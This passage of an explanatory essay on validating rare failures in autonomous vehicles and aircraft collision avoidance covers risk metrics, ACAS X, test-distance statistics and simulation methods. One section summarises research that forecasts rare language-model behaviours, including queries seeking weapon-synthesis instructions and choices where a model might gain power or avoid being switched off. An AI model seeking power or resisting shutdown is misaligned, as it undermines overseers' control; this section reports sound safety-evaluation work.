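
A second approach assesses each error by its effect on the car's current plan. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, a runtime monitor first reports that something is wrong, for instance that the radar has found a car the camera missed. The software then builds an alternative scene that includes the car. It samples 1,000 possible futures from each scene and gives each future a cost, which rises as the vehicle comes dangerously close to others. If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the alternative scene, the relative risk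 is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ).

R is the probability that the alternative scene's risk exceeds a limit θ when the perceived scene's risk does not. The limit is a high percentile of the costs in the perceived scene. The software raises an alarm if R is above 0.9 with 90 per cent confidence.

The definition distinguishes dangerous errors from dangerous situations. Suppose a car cuts in sharply. The software detects the car correctly but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. The situation is dangerous, but the error adds almost nothing to the risk, so the method doesn't count the error as a relevant failure.

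The researchers compared their method with two others by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of collisions that the alarms caught. Their method scored 0.86 and the others 0.43 and 0.39. The lowest-scoring method, which assumes that other road users steer towards a collision, flagged more than 90 of the 100 scenarios. However, the setting with the best F1 score isn't necessarily the safest. The table shows three settings of the percentile, with counts calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column again assumes that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

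| Percentile | False alarms | Missed collisions | F1 score | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 19 | 1 | 0.70 | 39 |
| 95th | 11 | 1 | 0.79 | 31 |
| 99th | 5 | 2 | 0.86 | 45 |

The setting with the highest F1 score does the most harm when the errors are weighted this way. It would do the least harm of the three only if a missed collision were less than six times as bad as a false alarm.

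The task was also easier in the experiment than it would be on the road. The researchers built the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene, so the method always had a nearly correct scene to compare with. A real monitor would have to work out what was missing.

A third approach uses human vision as the standard and needs no planner. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that a machine must cope with any change in an image that a person can cope with. For example, a tester could add fog to photographs step by step to find the point at which people begin to overlook pedestrians. If lighter fog than that made the detector miss pedestrians, the misses would count as failures.

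The rule is attractive because it replaces "works in fog" with a measurable limit, and developers can use it before a planner exists. But it applies only to changes in an image, so a detector can pass even if it misses the same person in both clear air and fog. Developers still need a separate requirement for the clear image. The rule also doesn't require a machine to detect what people cannot see, although a radar might detect a pedestrian whom no driver would notice in the dark. Like average accuracy, it treats missing the man on the balcony the same as missing the child on the road.

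### Better detection, worse braking

Better detection may not always lead to better driving. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the same detector on each image at low and at high resolution, passed both results to the same driving software, and scored each decision against what the scene required. In most images, the extra detail made no difference. On one set of 3,376 images, it changed the braking score in 273 and worsened it in about 40 per cent of those. Across their datasets and driving systems, that share ranged from 34 to 62 per cent.

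In one image, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software misjudged the bus's position and braked hard. This still counted as an improvement in detection, because the detector missed one fewer object. In other images, the higher resolution made the detector report objects that weren't there.

On a larger set of 34,149 images, using high resolution throughout reduced the total braking loss by 1.1 per cent. The 95 per cent interval ran from an 18.3 per cent increase to a 17.4 per cent reduction, so high resolution could have either increased or reduced the loss overall. The effect also depended on the driving software. Of 79 images that changed the result for both of two driving systems, 40 helped one system and harmed the other.

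These percentages may not carry over to commercial cars. Cong and Luong used general-purpose detectors that they had not trained further on driving images, and they scored one decision at a time. When they let 70 simulated situations continue for eight seconds, the single-decision score predicted the direction of the final effect in 57 per cent of them, which is not clearly better than chance. Still, their results are a good reason to test a new detector with the planner that will use it, even when it has better detection scores than the old one.

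### The same error in different places

A miss also does more harm in some places than in others. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a car that moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether its speed is above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car changes state. In the model, the perception system may overlook a hazard for a while, or the driving policy, the software that chooses the response, may respond badly to a detected hazard.

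The model gives the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours, roughly a year of non-stop driving. When perception missed 1 hazard in 1,000 and the policy responded perfectly to every hazard detected in time, that probability was 0.1 per cent. Missing 1 in 10,000 instead reduced it about tenfold. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident was 1.2 per cent.

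The model's inputs for perception and driving policy aren't comparable, because one is a probability per hazard and the other a rate over time, and the researchers chose both values. The results therefore don't establish that the policy matters more than perception, and the model is more useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on. When both parts could fail, the policy's failure rate after correct detection dominated the result, even when the policy was up to 1,000 times as likely to fail after a late detection. Late detections were rare, so the higher rate seldom applied. That finding could change if fog, for example, made the car overlook one hazard after another.

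A given probability of overlooking a hazard did the most damage in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving at intersections. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers improve perception in that order. The ranking depends partly on exposure, and some of it rests on very little data. The recordings contain 2,870 changes from fast driving to fast braking between intersections, but only 2 at intersections. The model also covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, and it counts every accident below 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as minor. Such a collision could easily kill a pedestrian, so including pedestrians might change the order.

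### A tuned decision rule: ACAS X

Engineers tuned the penalties for both kinds of error in one aviation decision rule over more than a year. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision roughly a minute or less before it could happen and tells them to climb or descend. The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), uses hand-written rules. It projects both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close, it chooses the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough vertical separation, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds.

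Simulations reported by Katz and colleagues suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advice. But as airspace became busier, TCAS gave more and more needless alerts. Engineers struggled to reduce them because changing one rule could affect safety in ways that were hard to predict.

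Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of these rules with a table of penalties. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet. For each combination of altitude difference, climb rates, remaining time and previous advisory, it calculates the expected penalty of every possible advisory, allowing for random movements by the other aircraft and slow reactions by pilots.

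In flight, ACAS X doesn't know exactly where the other aircraft is. It keeps a set of possible positions, each with a probability, and averages the costs over them. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 10 (all figures here are invented):

| Altitude difference | Probability | Collision risk with no advisory | Collision risk after "climb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
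| 400 feet | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 700 feet | 30% | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing has an expected cost of 45. Telling the pilot to climb has an expected cost of 12.5, made up of 10 for the advisory and 2.5 for the remaining risk, so the system issues the advisory. If new measurements change the three probabilities to 2, 18 and 80 per cent, the expected cost is 5.8 for doing nothing and 10.4 for the advisory, so the system issues no advisory.

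This extends the earlier threshold to a series of decisions and allows the system to wait. When two aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to delay an alert until it is clear which will pass above the other. The wait varies with the situation, unlike the fixed one-second delay in the Tempe car. When the aircraft are so close that neither a climb nor a descent would avoid a collision, the choice with the lowest penalty in the table is no advisory, because an alert would add a penalty and bring no benefit.

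No one can look up the right penalty for a needless alert, so the developers of ACAS X spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting the penalties and simulating the results. They measured safety by near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the probability of such an event with the system divided by the probability without it. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the International Civil Aviation Organization's targets for this ratio as 0.18 against aircraft without a collision avoidance system and 0.04 against aircraft with one. The developers also counted alerts in encounters that were not dangerous, and advisories that reversed an earlier one. The balance had to suit regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations as well as the engineers.

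In an evaluation during its development, ACAS X reduced both collision risk and the alert rate by 59 per cent compared with TCAS, and gave 28 per cent fewer disruptive alerts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also reports significant improvements in both safety and alert rates. ACAS X could reduce both missed conflicts and needless alerts because it takes into account the uncertainty in the other aircraft's position, while TCAS uses the same measurements but acts on a single best estimate.

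RTCA, the American body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists the current version of TCAS and two variants of ACAS X as the only collision avoidance systems mandated for operations in Europe.

Car makers could adopt the method of tuning penalties more easily than the table itself. Five quantities are enough to describe a vertical encounter between two aircraft, and most large aircraft report their own altitude. A street cannot be described so briefly, and pedestrians do not transmit their positions.

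Even in aviation, a system can work as designed without preventing a collision. In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet transport in nine years. Katz and colleagues write that the collision avoidance system TCAS performed as intended, and they cite the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with a version called ACAS Xr.

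## How much testing would show that a failure is rare?

A test fleet that has driven a million miles without killing anyone may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough to show otherwise. Road traffic in the United States kills about one person for every 90 million miles driven. Even a fleet with ten times that death rate would complete a million miles without a death about nine times out of ten.

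### The rule of three

A simple model gives the distance a tester would need. Suppose failures happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per mile. Over t miles the expected number of failures is rt, and the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of exactly k failures as

P(k) = e^(−rt) × (rt)^k / k!

For k = 0 this is e^(−rt). To rule out a rate of r, the tester needs a distance so long that a car with that rate would rarely complete it without a failure. If "rarely" means at most 5 per cent of the time, e^(−rt) must be no more than 0.05, so

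t ≥ −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for any unit of exposure. To claim that a screening program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 diseased eyes, a tester needs to run it on photographs of about 3,000 diseased eyes and find no misses.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95 per cent confidence" in the claim means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the car is safe.

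*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known in 2016, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A fleet of 2,000 cars would need seven and a half months, but the developer would have to put all of them on public roads before knowing whether they were safe enough.

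The distance also depends on the chosen confidence level. It is 422 million miles at 99 per cent and 64 million at 50 per cent, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

A good car can easily fail this test. A car as safe as human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate has a 22 per cent chance, and even one with a tenth of the human rate has only a 74 per cent chance.

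### When something goes wrong during the test

Testers can allow for some failures if they drive further. The table gives the distances needed to support the same claim about deaths, calculated with the Poisson formula and again with 95 per cent confidence.

| Deaths allowed | Miles required | Chance that a car with half the human death rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 22% |
| 1 | 435 million | 31% |
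| 2 | 578 million | 39% |
| 5 | 964 million | 57% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose a team plans for no deaths, but one occurs and the team extends the test to 435 million miles. A car whose death rate is exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. If the team would also extend the test after a second death, the chance is 9.4 per cent.

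Kalra and Paddock also asked what it would take to measure a car's death rate, or to prove an improvement over human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. To prove an improvement, they used the formula

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²,

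where H is the human rate, λ is the car's true rate, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of each kind of mistake the tester accepts. If the car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, 5 billion miles give only an even chance of proving it, and an 80 per cent chance takes 11 billion. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. For a car that is 5 per cent safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

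Injuries and crashes are more common, so testing can establish their rates sooner. These are the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated for all three:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
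| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of proving it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A developer could reach several of the figures in the last two columns, but a low crash rate does not show that the death rate is low. A car might avoid most minor crashes in town and still fail at high speed more often than people do.

Even these distances are based on the assumption that the human rate is known exactly and stays the same. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many drivers never report minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock mention a less demanding alternative, in which the developer has to prove only that the car is not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. That could shorten the test, but someone would have to justify the size of that margin.

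### From accident statistics to a test distance

An annex to ISO 21448 applies the rule of three to needless braking by automatic emergency braking (AEB). *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation step by step. The illustrative figures here are invented.

The starting point is the number of rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If the vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

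B = M / A.

With 700 billion kilometres and 175,000 collisions, B is 4 million kilometres. Since both statistics are uncertain, ISO suggests using the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, which makes the requirement stricter.

Two factors then adjust the result. Some collisions in the statistics happened because a driver braked for a good reason, so they are a poor comparison for braking at nothing. If they make up a fifth of the total, 140,000 collisions remain and B rises to 5 million kilometres. A safety factor, here 2, raises it to 10 million. The acceptance criterion is therefore at most one needless stop per 10 million kilometres, and the validation target follows from

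τ = −ln(α) / A_H,

where A_H is the accepted rate and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is worse than the limit. With α at 5 per cent, the test cars must drive 30 million kilometres without a needless stop. A hundred cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year would take three years. If a needless stop occurs before the end, the system has failed, and Betschinske and colleagues rule out extending the test for the reason given earlier. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the developers have to change the system and start again.

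This target is strict because it counts every needless stop as a collision, although most would not cause one. But it is also lenient, because it bases the number of collisions AEB may cause on all those that humans cause now, while AEB prevents only some of them. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further factor to correct for this.

The strict assumption greatly increases the required test distance. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in 20 per cent of needless stops, and its driver fails to stop in 10 per cent of those cases. One needless stop in 50 would then cause a collision. The same limit on collisions would allow one needless stop per 200,000 kilometres, and the required test distance would fall from 30 million kilometres to 600,000.

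The argument now depends mostly on those two percentages, and the calculation treats them as exact. If the true share of needless stops that cause a collision is one in ten, a system that just meets the new limit will cause five times as many collisions as the criterion permits. Betschinske and colleagues note that the method doesn't account for the confidence in each percentage, and that the percentages may depend on the system. For instance, a car that brakes more gently gives the following driver more time to react.

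For systems that take over the whole driving task, the same derivation gives distances too long for any developer to drive. A draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083 instead suggests that a system that drives itself but can ask the driver to take over should have about as much real-world test driving as current driver assistance systems. That amount is based on a judgement about reasonable effort rather than a risk limit.

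### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers met a harder version of this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this figure is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year working life. But the whole fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in that time, and the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure.

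In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

The usual response is to find faults and fix them, then predict from the trend how reliable the software has become. But testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the software less. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each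 caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli gave an example of a program whose failure rate fell with each repair. It failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Running several versions written by different programmers does not avoid the need for long testing either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If shared mistakes make them fail together once in 10 million hours instead, a century of testing would still probably produce no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability about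 a thousandfold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Some systems are easier to test because they act rarely and testers can run them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could be enough. Testers can't save time this way with a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second, or with a car's camera. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard behind ISO 26262, acknowledges that such reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

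### What earlier knowledge can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. Engineers may already have good reasons to expect a car to be safe, such as a sound design or a safe predecessor, and Bayesian statistics can take account of these reasons. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

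Littlewood and Strigini show what happens when an observer starts with no useful knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a further million is about 0.1 per cent. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion hours of operation without a failure first.

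Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution, but many could defend a single statement, such as being 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), a method that needs only statements like this. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with the statement, and CBI uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test.

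For a test without failures, that worst case is easy to find. Let b be the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, and suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the car achieves a better rate, ε. In the worst case, a car that achieves ε only just does so, and any other car is only just worse than b, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After t miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is

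θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−bt)).

The table applies this to road deaths. The limit b is the human rate, ε is a tenth of that rate, and the target is 95 per cent confidence.

| Prior belief that the car is at least ten times safer than humans | Miles required without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that CBI could make the test distance feasible if confidence is already fairly high. In the last row, however, the prior belief is enough to support the claim without any test driving. With a prior of 50 per cent, the assessor has to drive further than the rule of three requires, but the resulting claim is about the car itself and not only about the test.

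The argument then depends on the evidence for the prior. A developer might point to a method that has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if all n earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known. After ten successes that is 92 per cent, which would help a great deal in the table. But the ten successes would have to be earlier driving systems, each known to be ten times safer than people and similar enough to the new one to count, and nobody has that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini also found no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

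A death during the test means the prior must be chosen more carefully. The worst case is now that no car meeting the better rate ever fails. The death rules out such a car, so the confidence drops to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore adds a lower bound on the failure rate to the prior. An assessor might reasonably give some probability to a simple protection program having no faults, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that nobody can expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

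### Clusters, new roads and new software

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, that the test resembles later use, and that the software stays the same. Each assumption can be wrong, which usually makes a system look safer than it is.

Failures come in clusters when they share a cause. Suppose a metal bridge makes an AEB system brake, and test cars tend to cross that bridge several times or not at all. If needless stops come in groups of five on average, there are a fifth as many groups as stops, and a test is more likely to miss them all. The required distance grows fivefold, from 30 to 150 million kilometres in the earlier example. A developer can therefore learn more from a hundred trips on different roads than from a thousand on the same road.

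*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends CBI to this problem. In its example for automated vehicles, confidence can grow towards certainty when a test includes some failures. A plausible explanation is that an isolated failure is a sign that the tests varied, whereas a long run without failures may mean only that they were nearly identical.

The second assumption is that the exposure distribution, the mix of conditions the system meets, is the same in testing as in use. Suppose a car has 0.5 fatal failures per 100 million miles in dry weather and 20 in rain. If 1 per cent of the test miles are wet, the average is about 0.7, comfortably below the human rate. If customers drive the same car in rain for 10 per cent of their miles, the average is about 2.5, more than twice the human rate. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability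 figure from one environment to another, so they required test cases to be statistically representative of real use.

Test cars often carry an operator who takes over when something looks dangerous. The developer then has to work out whether the car would have crashed without the intervention, so a count of "no failures" depends partly on that analysis.

The assumption that the software stays the same is the hardest to defend, because developers of driving systems keep improving them. A fix may introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini say that the only way to gain high confidence in a repair seems to be running the changed software for a long time without any failure. On a strict view, miles driven before an update don't count as evidence for the new version. The 100-car fleet in the RAND example drives about 2.5 million miles in six weeks. If its developer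 released an update every six weeks, no version would reach 1 per cent of the 275 million miles.

An update that changes a warning sound seems too minor to justify discarding all the earlier evidence, though keeping all of it seems reckless if the update replaces the pedestrian detector. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of CBI that let an assessor reuse earlier evidence after a change if they can state how likely the new version is to be an improvement. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version meets the limit and 90 per cent confident that the new one is at least as safe. In the worst case the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up, leaving 85 per cent confidence that the new version meets the limit. The 90 per cent is again a judgement and needs as much scrutiny as the mileage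 evidence.

The same paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers release a system in stages and claim only that it will not fail during the next limited period. This is a more modest claim than one about a much longer period. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after 10 million miles without a failure, the chance of another million without one is 91 per cent even without prior knowledge, but the chance of another 275 million is under 4 per cent. Staged release limits the harm that can occur before the evidence improves, although the public bears the risk of each stage.

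### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test that records only whether a failure occurred misses information about near failures, some of which testers can recover for language models. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small probability of answering it, and testers can calculate that probability or estimate it by asking many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to predict failures in deployments far larger than the test.

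They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries, n, increases, with −ln p for the worst query falling as a power of n. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, the worst query in 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 60. The method fits this power law to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to larger n.

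In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions for making them. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, mostly by measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of only the worst ones.

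| Forecast of the worst query | Extrapolating from the ten worst | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | A factor of about 50 | A factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The average error was large, but 72 per cent of the forecasts from the ten worst queries were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority must have been very far off. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

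In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as a company might give a medical or sales assistant, and asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which might increase its power or keep it from being switched off. When no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal curve. Answers to two-option questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

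The method can also estimate the risk from many queries that each look harmless. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. But the deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and real services handle billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the line will extend that far, but they could not check this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas people who want harmful answers change their questions when the first ones fail.

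Car developers can similarly extrapolate from near misses, for example by measuring how close test cars come to other vehicles. Betschinske and colleagues list this approach, called extreme value analysis, as a possible way to shorten road tests, but they rate the threats to its validity from slight to significant. The method can predict a rare failure only if the failure is a more extreme version of something the developers already measure.

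## Can simulated search for failures replace test driving?

Developers who cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles can run part of the test in a simulator. But a simulator that copies ordinary traffic produces failures just as rarely. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of less than one collision per million encounters still takes 3 million encounters without a collision. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a truck on one cloud computer at about 47 seconds per encounter. At that speed, 3 million encounters would take four and a half years. A thousand computers could finish in two days for about $47,000, but the result would cover only one kind of encounter.

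Developers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. The conclusions they can draw about safety depend on what they searched for.

### Finding failures and counting them

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe each simulated test by its disturbances, x, such as sensor errors or the movements of other cars. A model, p(x), gives the probability of those disturbances in real use. The survey distinguishes three tasks:

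| Task | Definition | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Find any x that makes the system fail | That the system can fail in this way |
| Most-likely failure analysis | Find the failure with the highest p(x) | Which single failure is most probable |
| Failure probability estimation | Add up p(x) over every x that makes the system fail | How often the system fails |

The most likely failure may be a small part of the total risk. Suppose one failure of a braking system has a probability of one in a million, and 500 others each have a probability of one in ten million. Most-likely failure analysis would find the one-in-a-million failure, but the other 500 make up 98 per cent of the risk. Falsification is enough for engineers who want something to repair, but someone who has to approve the system needs the total probability of failure.

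A search goes faster if the simulator reports how close each run came to failing, for example the smallest gap between two vehicles. The search can then concentrate on disturbances that make the gap smaller.

A system may still fail even if the search finds no failures. Formal verification, which analyses a mathematical model of the system, can prove that no failure exists, but Corso and colleagues say it often can't handle large systems. More simulation runs can only increase confidence. The rule of three can't quantify that confidence, because a directed search doesn't choose its runs at random.

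### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the simulation and then corrects the result. Let p(x) be the probability of a situation in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulation, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. After n runs, the estimated failure probability is

P ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the weight of a run. Suppose dense fog occurs in 1 drive in 1,000, and a car crashes in 10 per cent of foggy drives but never in clear weather. The true crash probability is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random simulations would probably contain no crash. If the developer instead puts fog in half of the 1,000 runs, about 50 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated crash probability is 50 × 0.002/1,000, which is 1 in 10,000. The unweighted crash rate, 5 per cent, is 500 times too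 high. Random simulation would need more than 500,000 runs to reach the same precision.

The correction becomes unreliable if the simulation makes some dangerous situation too rare. Suppose the developer puts fog in 99 per cent of the runs, but the car can also crash in clear weather, though very rarely. Each clear run then has a weight of about 100. A single clear-weather crash in 1,000 runs would add 0.1 to the estimate, 1,000 times the contribution from fog. More often, no clear-weather crash occurs and the estimate is too low.

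Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) limit the weights by always drawing some runs from ordinary conditions (*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*). If a fraction α of the runs comes from the suspected failure region and the rest from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is one half.

They used this limit to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen level of confidence. In one example, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a range of heights. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent from random sampling and a true value of about 1.37 per cent. The improvement was small, and the search missed part of the failure region. The failure also happened about once in 70 runs, so the example is little evidence of how well the method works for failures that happen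 once in a million.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. A tester might find that the gap to the car ahead falls below 10 metres in a tenth of all runs, below 6 metres in a tenth of those, and so on until the gap is zero. If there are six steps, the collision probability is 0.1 to the power of six, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs at each step, the tester needs about 6,000 runs instead of several million.

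The tester starts each step by taking the runs that have already come close to failure and slightly changing their disturbances. The tester then uses a rule based on p(x) to choose which changed runs to keep, so that the sample still reflects how probable the runs are in real use. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo.

Subset simulation, like extrapolation from near misses, works poorly when a failure has no milder versions, for example when a car usually keeps a wide gap but sometimes fails to see a stationary lorry at all. The number of disturbances is another difficulty. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a car maker said they already used similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a traffic scenario was a key limitation.

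### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. The program plays the part of an adversary and chooses the disturbance at each moment of a simulated encounter. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, it receives

- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at each moment, which is more negative for unlikely disturbances;
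- a large penalty if the encounter ends without a failure;
- no penalty if the system fails.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so two disturbances with a probability of 10 per cent each reduce the total reward by as much as one with a probability of 1 per cent. If the penalty for ending without a failure is large enough, the most probable sequence that causes a failure has the highest total reward.

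The ACAS X validation team used this method on prototypes of the aircraft collision avoidance system. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing*, they searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions and reported the results to the developers. The simulator contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, which made it hard to control every disturbance directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the adversary instead chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. Each seed produces a particular series of random events, so the adversary's choice of seeds affected how an encounter unfolded.

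### A runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combined all three tasks in one method and applied it to a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. They generated the images with a flight simulator, varying the angle of descent from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway.

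Their method, Bayesian safety validation, fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far. For any angle and distance, the surrogate predicts whether the detector will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three tests, all chosen with some regard to how likely the conditions are in real use:

- one where the surrogate is most uncertain;
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure;
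- one inside a predicted failure region.

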